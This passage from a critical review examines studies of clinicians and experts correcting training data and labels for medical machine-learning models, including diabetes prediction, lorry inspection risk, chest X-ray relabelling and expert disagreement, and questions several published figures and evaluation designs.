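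Neither screen let a nurse replace a wrong value with the right one. Setting a lower limit on insulin deletes the whole record of every woman whose insulin is listed as zero, including her valid glucose and blood pressure readings. If clinics mostly measured insulin in women they suspected of having diabetes, this would remove the measurement errors but leave those women overrepresented in the training data.

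At least some health workers recognised that the zeros were errors. In interviews with 30 people, one said of the extreme values that "maybe it's not the patients, but instead, there's something wrong in the system". They did not all agree on which variables matter. Another interviewee thought that doctors who specialise in hormones might consider insulin important, but that nurses don't. Nobody counted how many faulty or good values the participants removed.

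### Fifteen minutes to raise the accuracy

The main EXMOS experiment had 70 participants, recruited through the University of Maribor in Slovenia. They were nurses, trainees, paramedics and healthcare assistants who had cared for diabetes patients, and 63 were under 30. The model was 80% accurate on test data at the start. Participants had 15 minutes to improve its accuracy and could retrain it as often as they liked.

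Bhattacharya and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three displays to find out which explanations would help most. One described the training data, including the spread of each variable, notable oddities and a data-quality score. Another described the model, including its main decision rules and most influential variables. The third combined the two. An attempt counted as successful if it raised the model's accuracy above the original 80%.

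| Display | Participants | Raised the accuracy (as published) | Success per manual attempt | Success per automatic attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 25 | 59.25% | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Model | 27 | 40% | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Both | 18 | 88.8% | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The first two percentages can't be right for groups of those sizes, because no whole number of people out of 25 makes 59.25% and none out of 27 makes 40%. But 16 of 27 is 59.26% and 10 of 25 is 40%, so somebody seems to have mixed up the two groups.

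The most likely explanation for the mistake is that someone divided each count by the size of the other group. If so, the correct shares are 16 of 25 (64%) and 10 of 27 (37%), and 42 of the 70 participants raised the accuracy. The group sizes are probably right, because the published statistics on participants' trust in the system fit groups of 25 and 27. The results probably also belong to the groups they were reported for, because the training-data group is ahead both in the success rates per attempt and in the summary in *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2023).

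The order of the displays stays the same, but the combined display's lead is less secure than it looks. Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who did not finish the tasks or the questionnaire. If the groups started at about the same size, the combined display lost about 13 people, while the other two lost six and four. Its users also reported a heavier workload, so those who struggled may have given up. If all 13 had failed to improve the model, the combined display's success rate would be 16 of 31, or 52%. The training-data display would have the same rate if its missing participants had also failed.

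Bhattacharya and colleagues also report inconsistent statistics for the difference in final accuracy between the combined display and the training-data display. They give p = 0.004, the probability of a gap at least that large if the displays worked equally well. But the test statistic printed beside it (U = 142.5) gives a p of about 0.04 for groups of 25 and 18, which is above the threshold of 0.0167 they had set to allow for several comparisons. The evidence that the combined display was better than the model display is stronger, with a reported p of 0.001.

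### By hand or by automatic correction

In every EXMOS group, manual attempts succeeded more often than automatic ones. But participants chose when to use each method, so the comparison wasn't a fair test. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) ran a fairer one in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees online and gave half only the manual screen and half only the automatic one. The data had the same faults, and everyone saw the combined display and had ten minutes.

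| | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 37 |
| Raised the accuracy | 84% | 67% |
| Success per attempt | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The percentages represent about 31 and 25 people, and a gap of six could easily be due to chance. The final accuracies differ more clearly. If someone picked one participant at random from each group, the one who worked by hand would have the more accurate model about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Manual changes took more clicks, but the two groups retrained the model about equally often.

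Some people in the manual group made the model worse, though Bhattacharya and colleagues don't say how many. Judging by the success rates, 29% of manual attempts and 49% of automatic ones did not improve the model's accuracy. One participant worried that "incorrect changes can be too risky" with medical data.

Manual changes may have done better because the health workers knew which values were impossible and which variables they could do without. It might also be because sliders offer far more settings than tick-boxes. Someone who moves a limit on glucose up and down can produce dozens of slightly different models, and one of them may happen to score well. Since all the participants were health workers, the experiment can't separate the effect of medical knowledge from the effect of having more settings to try. A third group, with the same sliders but no medical training, would have helped.

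### Tuning against a visible test score

A further difficulty is that participants in both studies, EXMOS and the one by Bhattacharya and colleagues, could retrain the model repeatedly to maximise its accuracy. In EXMOS, the "overall prediction accuracy" on the screen was the model's accuracy on the test data. Participants saw it after every retraining, were told to make it as high as possible, and had to return to their highest-scoring settings before they finished.

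Test data can show how a model will do on new cases only if nobody has used them to choose the model. If people try many versions and keep the one with the best test score, they are partly choosing the version that happens to suit those test patients. Researchers call this overfitting to the test set.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 150 test patients, and that a participant makes a change with no real value. The retrained model gets ten patients' results the other way round: some that it had right are now wrong, and some that it had wrong are now right, with equal probability. The score goes up if more than five of the ten changes are for the better, which happens 38% of the time. If q is the probability of a lucky rise and a person makes k independent attempts, the probability of at least one rise is

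1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.38 and five attempts, that is about 91%. The best of the five scores would average about 2.4 percentage points above the starting score, even though none of the changes had any value. Real attempts are less independent, because people build on their earlier changes, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, the finding that 84% or 89% of people improved the score is much weaker evidence than it seems.

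Success per attempt is a better guide because it also counts failures. The rates for manual changes, 64% to 75% in three of the four groups that could make them, are well above the 38% in the example. But both studies measured success against the original model, not against the previous attempt. If a participant's first change is lucky and stays in place, the next few attempts may count as successes even if they don't improve the model further.

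The participants' limits could also raise the accuracy score without improving the model if they removed difficult patients from the test data. For example, a model that gets 120 of 150 test patients right has an accuracy of 80%. If a limit removes 30 patients, half of whom the model got wrong, the same model gets 105 of the remaining 120 right, or 87.5%. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe the limits as changes to the training data, but the EXMOS paper doesn't specify whether the software also applied them to the test patients. Neither paper reports a score on patients whom the participants hadn't used to guide their changes.

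The experiments therefore show that health workers can raise the accuracy displayed on screen, but not that the resulting models would predict diabetes better in other women. The gains may well be partly real, since removing impossible values often helps. But an EXMOS interviewee who had seen only the model display said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher," and the researchers couldn't be sure of the reason with this design either.

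Researchers can remedy this by dividing the data into three parts: one for training, one for the score that participants see, and one that stays hidden until each participant has chosen a final version. With only 768 records, the hidden part would be small, so they would have to repeat the split many times or find another group of patients. They could also have a program try random limits for 15 minutes and keep the best result, to show how much of the gain comes from searching alone.

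### Peer approval and rollback

Bhattacharya and colleagues knew that participants could make the model worse. In the EXMOS interviews, six of the ten people who had seen only the model display feared that wrong changes would cause poor predictions. One suggested that a group of nurses could set the limits together, and another that individuals could propose changes for a group of nurses and doctors to accept or decline.

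Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore recommend peer approval, in which a health worker would propose a change and a panel of lead doctors, lead nurses or medical researchers would decide whether to adopt it. They argue that this would protect important training data from deletion. They also recommend rollback, in which the software would keep every version of the data and let users return to any of them. The software should also warn users when a change removes a large share of the patients. In the later paper, they propose including machine-learning specialists in the group, and warn that direct control over training data could lead to overfitting without thorough checks by these specialists.

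Four of the 30 interviewees supported peer approval, and three wanted a history of changes with rollback. Apart from these few opinions, only common sense supports the two features. Nobody has compared a panel's decisions with those of individuals working alone.

Rollback helps when someone deletes half the dataset by mistake. It doesn't prevent overfitting to the test set, and could make it worse, because users can easily try many changes and return to the version with the highest score. A panel could also cause overfitting if its members approve whatever raises the accuracy. The panel would offer more protection if they had to judge the medical reason for a change before seeing its effect. "Blood pressure can't be zero" is a good reason whatever happens to the score, while "accuracy went up when I removed women over 60" is not. The members should also come from different hospitals, so that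 they don't all share habits.

### Creating records for under-represented patients

Deleting faulty records can't help patients who hardly appear in the data. Collecting more records from such patients is the best solution but often impractical, so developers sometimes generate artificial records instead. Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025), in *Explanatory Debiasing*, asked 35 health workers to guide this process. They were doctors, nurses, paramedics, medical assistants and researchers who worked with diabetes patients. Fifteen had three years' experience or less. The team recruited them online and tested their knowledge with a questionnaire but did not check their licences.

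A model trained on 4,303 patient records predicted type 2 diabetes with about 93% accuracy. Each record had 17 inputs, including glucose, cholesterol, smoking and family history. Participants looked for groups with few patients and told the software which groups to enlarge and by how much. The software generated new records with CTGAN, a method that trains one neural network to produce records and another to distinguish them from real ones. Participants could edit or delete the new records before adding them to the training data and retraining the model. They had 30 minutes and could repeat the process.

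Two measures were used to check whether the groups had become more balanced. The representation rate is the size of a group divided by the size of the largest group for the same variable. If a dataset has 500 patients with mild disease, 250 with severe disease and 150 with moderate disease, the rate for moderate disease is 150/500, or 0.3. Coverage depends on whether each group reaches a minimum size, such as 200 patients.

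Thirty-one of the 35 participants improved both measures, by about 4% and 6% on average, and nobody made them worse. Doctors raised the representation rate more than nurses or other health workers did, and people with over five years' experience did better on both measures than people with less.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any new record in a small group raises that group's rate, whether or not it describes a believable patient. Balanced data also may not represent the patients the model will be used on. One participant objected that it was unrealistic to expect every category to be balanced, and wanted to choose the ones that mattered.

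Twenty-four of the 35 participants raised the model's accuracy, by an average of 2.1%, and the other 11 left it unchanged. The researchers also wrote a program that adjusted the generator automatically to maximise the two balance measures, and the resulting model reached 93.8% accuracy. They report that participants beat this by 1.3% on average, which doesn't quite fit the other figures. If the 2.1% means percentage points, the average gain across all 35 people is 1.4 points, which would put the group only about 0.6 points ahead of the program.

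The comparison also favoured the participants. The program was meant to improve balance and did not edit generated records. The participants could edit records, see the accuracy after each retraining and discard attempts that lowered it, which may be why nobody finished below the starting point. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend in their guidelines that the final evaluation use a "separate and untouched dataset", but the accuracies they report come from the logs of the application where participants had been watching the score. They also report accuracy for all patients together, so the results don't show whether the model improved for the under-represented groups it was supposed to help.

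Some evidence suggests that medical knowledge made a difference. Participants who raised the accuracy made about as many edits as those who did not, but over 28% more of their edits were to diagnostic measures such as glucose and cholesterol. The generator seemed to make more mistakes with these values, particularly when people asked it for many new records based on only a few real patients. Some participants generated more than 50,000 records, far too many to check by hand. Yet doctors did not achieve significantly higher accuracy than nurses or other health workers, nor did more experienced participants outperform less experienced ones significantly.

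The data-quality score fell after the participants' changes. There were fewer outliers, but the inputs had become more strongly correlated, which lowers the score. Bhattacharya and colleagues think that the participants were restoring correlations that exist in real patients. One participant, for example, had corrected records that combined a very low BMI with very high blood pressure, reasoning that thin people generally have low blood pressure.

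That explanation may be right, but some thin people do have high blood pressure. A reviewer who "corrects" their records makes the data fit textbook patterns but represent real patients less accurately. Participants in the census experiment similarly flagged unusual but valid records. Because the patients here are artificial, nobody can look up their true values, so researchers would have to compare the edited records with real patients from the same small groups to find out which edits were improvements.

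### Road inspectors and a model's confident mistakes

The health workers changed data themselves and saw the effect within minutes. In a Dutch project, experts instead explained their work to data scientists, who then decided what to change. The Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate checks lorries for violations such as overloading, driving too long without rest, and tampering with the tachograph, the device that records a lorry's speed and distance. Its data scientists had used records of past inspections to build a model that estimated the risk that a lorry was breaking the rules.

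*Exploring the Role of Domain Experts in Characterizing and Mitigating Machine Learning* (Hoogland, Schuur and colleagues, 2021) describes three kinds of meeting with inspectors. Seven inspectors first listed the signs they look for in a lorry. Four then discussed which available data might capture those signs. Finally, three judged eight lorries from past inspections. The model had been right about three of these lorries and wrong about the other five, which the researchers had chosen as examples of confident mistakes. The inspectors gave their own opinion of each lorry before they saw the model's prediction.

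The inspectors agreed with the model on all eight, including the five it had got wrong. For example, they expected a lorry with a predicted risk of 91% to be in violation, but it had passed its inspection, and they expected one with a predicted risk of 4.5% to be fine, but it was in violation. Hoogland (2022), in *Characterization and Mitigation of High-Confidence Errors*, the longer account of the project, considers this agreement a good sign for the inspectors' trust in the model, but it also means that they found none of its mistakes.

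Eight lorries is a very small sample, and the test had other weaknesses. The inspectors saw a photograph of each lorry, could look it up in their own system, and already knew some of the vehicles or companies. One of the five "confident" mistakes had a predicted risk of only 52%. Even a lorry with a 78% risk should pass its inspection about one time in five, so a pass may not mean that anything is wrong with the data or the model. Hoogland and colleagues similarly note that some of the lorries that passed might well fail on another day.

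The agreement is less surprising given that the model had learned from the inspectors' own choices of which lorries to stop. It relied heavily on the place, month and day of the inspection. Inspectors go where they expect to find violations, and the model had learned to associate those places with risk. The data scientists found this distribution problem by analysing which variables influenced the model most, not by asking the inspectors about its mistakes.

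The meetings were more useful for explaining how the work is done. Hoogland spent a day with inspectors of dangerous goods and learned that they work separately from the other inspectors and had no need for a risk model. The inspectors also said that risk varies with the season, the type of freight and the condition of the bodywork. The review of the eight lorries showed that some companies had an age of zero because their real age was missing. This was potentially serious because company age was the most influential variable in one version of the model, which treated young companies as riskier, so a company with no recorded age would have looked brand new. Hoogland recommended marking missing ages with a distinct value such as −1.

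The data scientists removed the latitude, longitude, month and day of each inspection. They added more information on maintenance and ownership, and more from ten road sites that automatically weigh passing lorries, such as how often a vehicle was overloaded and when it usually drove. They also stopped training the model to predict violations that involved only dangerous goods.

Hoogland, Schuur and colleagues mention only a "slight model performance improvement", without a figure. The thesis gives numbers:

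| | Original model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all inspected lorries in violation | 33.0% | 23.5% |
| Share of flagged lorries in violation | 56.8% | 52.1% |
| Second figure divided by the first | 1.72 | 2.22 |

The final model's warnings were right less often than the original's. But with dangerous goods left out, there were also fewer violations to find, so Hoogland divides the share of correct warnings by the share of all lorries in violation and reports an improvement of 28.9%. The improvement is much smaller if we instead measure how far each model got from random selection towards perfect selection. The original model covered 36% of that distance and the final one 37%. Neither calculation can establish how much the model improved, because the two versions were predicting different things.

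The fall in the overall error rate in an intermediate version, from 32.3% to 23.5%, is also weak evidence of improvement, because the error rate of a model that called every lorry compliant would have fallen from 33.0% to 23.5%. The project's purpose was to reduce confident mistakes, but a measure of the model's confidence in the worst fifth of its mistakes went from 0.704 in the original version to 0.705 in the final one.

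The changes may have helped more than these scores show. The test data came from the same inspections as the training data, so a model that had learned where inspectors like to work would score well on both. Removing the location could lower the model's score while making it more useful on roads that inspectors rarely check. To find out, the inspectorate would have to stop some lorries at random and compare both models' predictions for them.

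## Clinicians relabelling medical images and patient records

The health workers in the diabetes studies could change a model's inputs but not its labels. Clinicians more often look at an image or a patient's record and decide whether its label is right. How much they can improve the labels depends partly on where the labels came from.

### Where medical labels come from

Labelling medical images takes the least work when the labels come from text that a hospital already has. A radiologist who examines an X-ray writes a short report, and software searches the report for mentions of disease. *CheXpert* (2019) describes 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital that software labelled this way, marking 14 findings as positive, negative or uncertain.

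The software can misread a report, for example by overlooking the "no" in "no sign of pneumonia". In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts checked 120 CheXpert images and 120 images from MIMIC's chest X-ray collection. Each expert disputed 41% to 51% of the labels they checked from each collection. The researchers then looked up the reports for the 70 CheXpert images whose label at least one expert had disputed. The report supported the expert in 64 cases and the original label in five.

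Better software can fix many of these errors, but no software can recover a finding that the radiologist never wrote down. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used language models to find labels in a large set of chest CT scans that didn't match the scans' reports.

Such omissions can be very common. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, had radiologists review 2,160 chest X-rays from MIMIC. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 1,080 of them, but the labels taken from the reports marked only 14 of these as positive. Of the other 1,066 reports, 55 denied an enlarged heart and 1,011 didn't mention one. The researchers suggest that radiologists on acute wards concentrate on the urgent question and leave out long-standing conditions. The labels agreed better with the radiologists' readings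 for fluid around the lungs (kappa 0.32) than for enlarged hearts (kappa 0.01).

The sample left out anyone who went to intensive care, so the result may not hold for the sickest patients. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues also report that nearly half of the X-rays labelled "no finding" showed an enlarged heart. But exactly half of their matched sample had an enlarged heart, so that share is probably much lower in an ordinary set of X-rays.

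Having someone read the image directly avoids both problems but creates others. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), one group of radiologists read 1,000 chest X-rays and another group read the reports. In 239 cases the report was normal but the image readers found something wrong, and in 194 cases the report was abnormal but the image readers found nothing wrong. The image readers aren't necessarily right, because the radiologist who wrote the report may have known the patient's history. Some labels can't be checked from the image alone. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) notes that one large collection treats pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration as separate categories, although radiologists can rarely tell them apart without clinical information.

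A panel of readers is more reliable than a single reader but costs more. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 specialist radiologists checked labels that a language model had extracted from reports. Three radiologists reviewed each X-ray, choosing "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree" for the suggested labels. Showing readers suggested labels saves time but may bias them towards those labels. A common compromise is to use panels only for the test data. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for chest X-ray models, took its training labels from reports and had radiologists review its test labels.

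### Ranking images by likely label error

If clinicians can't check every image, somebody has to choose which ones they see. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, propose a method that puts the clearest label errors first. They train a model on the faulty labels and have it estimate the probability of each possible label for every image. They then calculate

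score = cross-entropy − entropy

The cross-entropy measures how improbable the current label is according to the model. If an image has only one label so far, this is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to that label. The entropy measures the model's uncertainty, and is highest when the model gives every label the same probability. The entropy is subtracted to move ambiguous images down the list, because annotators need more time to settle them.

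For an X-ray labelled "no pneumonia", the score works out as follows:

| Model's probability of pneumonia | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

With only two possible labels, subtracting the entropy doesn't change the order of the images that matter, which are those whose label the model gives a probability below one half. For these images, both the cross-entropy and the full score rise as that probability falls. Bernhardt and colleagues found that the entropy made little difference for X-rays and left it out of that test. The entropy can matter when there are more categories, because the model may give a label a low probability without giving a high one to any of the others.

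Annotators then label the top image one at a time until one label has more votes than any other. The original label counts as one vote. Confirming a correct label therefore takes only one annotator who agrees, while fixing a wrong one takes at least two, because the first new label only produces a tie. Difficult images can take many more. The software then ranks the remaining images again, optionally after retraining its model on the corrections so far. The process stops when the annotators have given a fixed number of labels.

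This voting rule protects correct labels that the software ranks too high. In a task with two categories, a label changes only after two annotators in a row reject it, as in the earlier example with a second reviewer.

### A chest X-ray test with simulated radiologists

To test the method, Bernhardt and colleagues needed images with both faulty and corrected labels. They took 26,684 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a public collection with labels extracted from reports. Radiologists had later re-examined these X-rays for a competition and marked cloudy areas that suggested pneumonia. The researchers used the radiologists' answers as reference labels and the original labels as the faulty ones. Of the 808 X-rays originally labelled "pneumonia", the radiologists had found such an area in only 367.

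The old labels "consolidation" and "infiltration" may or may not indicate pneumonia, so they could not be converted to a yes or no. For the 12,539 images with one of these labels but not "pneumonia", the researchers instead took the radiologists' answers and flipped a random 10%. The finished set had 3,352 wrong labels, or 12.6%. About 1,250 of these were random flips, which are probably easier to find than real errors because they follow no pattern that the model could learn.

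When the software selected an image during the test, a program supplied the new label instead of a radiologist. For clear images it always gave the reference label, and for difficult ones it gave the right answer about two-thirds of the time. The researchers ran a similar test on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 crowd-worker labels each, and drew the new labels from those. Neither test therefore simulated annotators getting tired, and the first did not simulate radiologists sharing a misconception about a clear image.

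When a standard model ranked the images, the X-ray set needed a third as many new labels to reach 90% correct as it did when images came up in random order. The photographs needed 40% as many. The largest reduction the researchers reported was fourfold.

The 90% target makes the X-ray result look better than it is. Since 87.4% of the labels were already correct, reaching 90% meant fixing only about 680 of the 3,352 errors. Those were presumably the easiest to find, so the saving on the rest may well be smaller. The ranking also depends on probabilities from a model trained on faulty labels, and those probabilities can be unreliable. In the pulse-recording study, Ding and colleagues found that a network trained on the original labels gave flawed recordings scores close to zero. When only 10% of the labels were flipped, the network's scores became much more scattered, even for flawless recordings.

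To measure the effect on training, Bernhardt and colleagues used 5,000 of the photographs, 30% of them mislabelled. They relabelled about a third of the photographs, retrained the models and tested them on 50,000 others with correct labels.

| Model | Accuracy before relabelling | After relabelling | With every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 64.1% | 68.4% to 70.9% | 73.6% |
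| Network first trained on images without labels | 78.7% | 79.4% to 80.3% | 80.7% |

Relabelling recovered between a third and four-fifths of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, depending on which model did the ranking. But training the network on unlabelled images first, which needs no annotators, gained more than 14 points. The images were photographs of everyday things such as cats, so we can't infer from these results how much a chest X-ray model would gain.

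The researchers also tried ranking images by how much the model was expected to learn from them. This ranking led to far fewer corrected labels, but the retrained network was almost as accurate (68.3% against 68.4%). The result supports the earlier point that the number of errors fixed is a poor guide to how much a model improves.

To see how label errors affect evaluation, they compared two models on a test set in which 40% of the labels were wrong. The errors depended on the image, and the training labels had the same kind of errors.

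| Test labels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 69.9% | 65.8% |
| 40% wrong | 45.9% | 46.5% |
| After relabelling 10% of the images | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| After relabelling 20% of the images | 55.9% | 55.3% |

A developer relying on the faulty test labels would have chosen the worse model. Relabelling 10% of the test images put the better model, Model A, ahead, but by less than the variation between repeated runs. After 20% were relabelled, the gap was still far smaller than the true one. When the errors were random, the better model stayed ahead throughout. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend getting the test labels to an acceptable standard before using the rest of the budget on training labels.

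### Retraining on labels that experts have corrected

In *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), pathologists provided corrections for a model meant to find clumps of immune proteins in electron microscope images of kidney biopsies, which help doctors diagnose kidney disease. Five medical students with basic training drew boxes around the clumps, and three pathologists with over ten years' experience provided the reference labels.

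The pathologists first labelled 40 random images. The researchers trained one model on all of these labels and another on only those that matched the students' labels. Software then compared both models' predictions with the students' boxes on the remaining images and sent the pathologists the 40 images with the strongest disagreement. After four such rounds, the pathologists had labelled 200 of the 747 training images. On the rest, the software corrected simple errors and passed difficult ones to the pathologists with the models' suggestions.

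Tan and colleagues scored the retrained model by average precision, which rises as a model finds more of the clumps with fewer false alarms. They assumed that a pathologist's label costs ten times as much as a student's.

| Training labels | Average precision | Share of the cost of full expert labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Students' labels | 48.4% | 4% |
| Corrected, first 200 images chosen at random | 64.1% | 32% |
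| Corrected, images chosen by disagreement | 67.2% | 27% |
| Pathologists' labels throughout | 70.1% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from correcting the labels. Choosing the images well added three points and lowered the cost. But the pathologists also labelled the whole training set for the last row of the table, so the saving is calculated, and nobody has shown it in practice. The test images came from the same laboratory as the training images. The researchers say they chose the test images at random from 1,112 images of 202 patients, so some patients probably had images in both sets. Bui and colleagues' first run on the Boston X-rays showed that this kind of overlap can make results misleading.

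Correction helped much less in López-Pérez, Amgad and colleagues' (2021) *Learning from crowds in digital pathology using scalable variational Gaussian processes*. Twenty medical students and recent graduates marked tumour, connective tissue and immune cells in images of breast cancer, and senior pathologists corrected most of their work. A model trained on the corrected labels was 85.8% accurate, compared with 84.6% for the same kind of model trained on the uncorrected ones.

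Software closed nearly all of that gap without the corrections. It estimated how often each student mistook one tissue type for another, such as connective tissue for tumour, and gave less weight to labels that the student tended to get wrong. It compared the students on ten regions that all of them had marked. This should work well when people make different mistakes, but a mistake that everyone makes would look like agreement.

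MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can calculate a medical risk score, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from a description of the case. Its creators produced the answer labels by using GPT-4 to extract the facts and scripts to do the calculations. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of a newer language model recalculate each answer, and accepted a new label if at least four agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the description.

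Three physicians then worked out 50 of the answers themselves. They agreed with the new labels 74% of the time and with the old ones 20% of the time. The researchers had picked cases where the two sets of labels differed most, so the 20% is a poor estimate of the old labels' accuracy across the whole benchmark.

Ye and colleagues also trained one model on the old labels and another on the new ones, with everything else the same. The model trained on the new labels did 13.5 percentage points better on the cases that physicians had labelled. This is good evidence that better labels produced a better model, because physicians, not the software that had corrected the training labels, supplied the test answers. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary cases, where the old labels were more often correct. The result also doesn't show that physicians are good at correcting training data, since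 the software made those corrections.

None of these studies tested a retrained model on patients from another hospital. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues couldn't compare training on the old labels with training on the new ones, because the old labels marked too few enlarged hearts for a model to learn from. Their model, trained on the radiologists' labels, reached an AUROC of 0.853 on other patients from the same collection.

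### How far experts agree

Experts often disagree, though these studies treat their answers as correct. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues at Google measured how often experts disagree about photographs of the retina, which doctors use to check for eye damage from diabetes, in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017). Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-step scale from no disease to the most advanced stage, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs separately.

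The table compares each grader with the consensus. Kappa is weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones, and sensitivity is for moderate or worse disease.

| Grader | Weighted kappa | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, individually | 0.80 to 0.91 | 74% to 82% |
| Retina specialists, majority vote | 0.91 | 88% |
| Ophthalmologists, individually | 0.80 to 0.84 | 75% to 76% |
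| Ophthalmologists, majority vote | 0.87 | 84% |

Even the specialists' majority vote missed disease in 25 of the 210 photographs that the consensus graded as moderate or worse. Graders rarely reported moderate or worse disease in the other photographs, with specificities of at least 97.5%. Their errors were systematic, so a model trained on individual grades would tend to learn to overlook disease.

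The comparison favoured the specialists because the consensus was their own, yet two of the three were no more sensitive than the ophthalmologists. Many of the ophthalmologists' errors were perceptual. Their majority grade differed from the consensus on 193 photographs. In 69 of these, they had missed a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and in another 39 the dispute was over whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. Discussion helped with both problems and led the specialists to agree on more precise boundaries between grades.

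Krause and colleagues used adjudicated grades for only 3,737 photographs, equal to about 0.22% of the number in the training data, to choose the model's settings but not to train it. The model's AUROC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, up from 0.942 for an earlier version. The researchers credit the adjudicated grades for part of the improvement, but they also added training data, used sharper images, changed the type of network and combined ten models. They didn't build the same model with ordinary grades for comparison.

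There is better evidence that adjudicated test labels can reveal an improvement. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the researchers scored the model against the consensus, but by less than 0.01 when they scored it against the majority vote. Mild disease can consist of a few tiny bulges, which human graders often miss, so scoring against the majority vote would have counted the model as wrong for finding them.

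Experts disagree more when no visible sign can settle a judgement. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used grades from 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had graded the same 60 sets of six values, such as heart rate and adrenaline dose, from A (fairly stable) to E (extremely ill). Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.38.

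The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 on 2,600 sets of readings from HiRID, a Swiss intensive-care database. Agreement between pairs of models averaged a kappa of only 0.26 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. All 11 had learned from the same readings, so the choice of consultant greatly affected the grades a model gave new patients elsewhere. One consultant gave grade C to 3% of the readings and another to 37%, although both graded consistently enough for a model to learn their grading patterns.

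Sylolypavan and colleagues also looked for the best way to combine the consultants' grades. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 was right 25% of the time on HiRID. The figure rose to 44% when the vote included only consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well. Sylolypavan and colleagues recommend checking how reproducible each consultant's grades are before taking a vote.

The evidence for that advice is weak. Half of the test patients were about to leave intensive care alive and half were about to die, and the researchers counted A as the right answer for the first half and E for the second. A model that always answered A would have scored 50%. The consultants had also graded how ill a patient was, which isn't a forecast for the next hour, so those who rarely used A and E looked worse than they were. In a further test with several hours of readings per patient, the consultants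 whose grades were easiest to reproduce had the better models under one scoring rule and the worse models under another.

### Errors that the test labels share

Experts who agree can still be wrong in the same way, and test scores may not reveal it. Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023) showed this with dental X-rays in *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*. Two dentists had drawn boxes as tightly as they could around deposits of tartar. The researchers then made the boxes larger or smaller, trained a model on each version, and tested it on both accurate boxes and boxes with the same fault as its training data.

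When both the training and test boxes were accurate, average precision was 0.77. When the researchers doubled the area of every training box but kept the test boxes accurate, it fell to 0.24. When the test boxes had the same fault as the training boxes, average precision did not fall significantly, even with boxes 60 times too large. A team that drew both sets of boxes in the same careless way would therefore not have noticed the problem from its test results.

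Despite the drop to 0.24, the model could still find the tartar, but it drew the boxes too large. A predicted box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A perfectly centred box with twice the right area has an overlap of exactly half, so any further inaccuracy makes it a miss. The same rule may explain part of the large gain in Tan and colleagues' kidney study, where students had sometimes drawn one box around several clumps.

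Faulty test labels concealed the effect of consistent errors, but they exaggerated the effect of inconsistent ones. The researchers made a third of the boxes too large and a third too small, to imitate three annotators with different habits. At a deviation of 20%, the model did significantly worse on test labels with the same inconsistency, but on accurate test labels the drop was significant only at 30%.

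Correcting all the data with the same software can cause similar trouble. *Optimizing CNN-Based Diagnosis of Knee Osteoarthritis* used Cleanlab, a program that flags likely label errors with a technique called confident learning, to relabel both the training and test images. The aim was to make the test more reliable. But if the software has a bias, a model that learns the same bias will score better without diagnosing osteoarthritis any more accurately.

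A model's measured performance also depends on which test labels the experts review. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, ophthalmologists re-examined a sample of retinal photographs on which a model and human graders disagreed, without knowing the earlier grades. The researchers then used the error rates in this sample to correct the results for 736,083 images. Reviewing only disagreements is efficient, but it can only raise the model's measured performance. Each label that the experts overturn in the model's favour removes an apparent error, while images that the model and the graders both got wrong still count as correct.

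A check on blood samples suggests that such shared errors can be common. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a model that looks for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Three epidemiologists reviewed 84 images without knowing the labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72. They agreed with the model on six of its 11 apparent false alarms and three of its 33 apparent misses. They also reviewed 20 images that both the label and the model called negative, and judged five of them positive. A review of the disagreements alone would have missed all five, although 20 images is a small sample.

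### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

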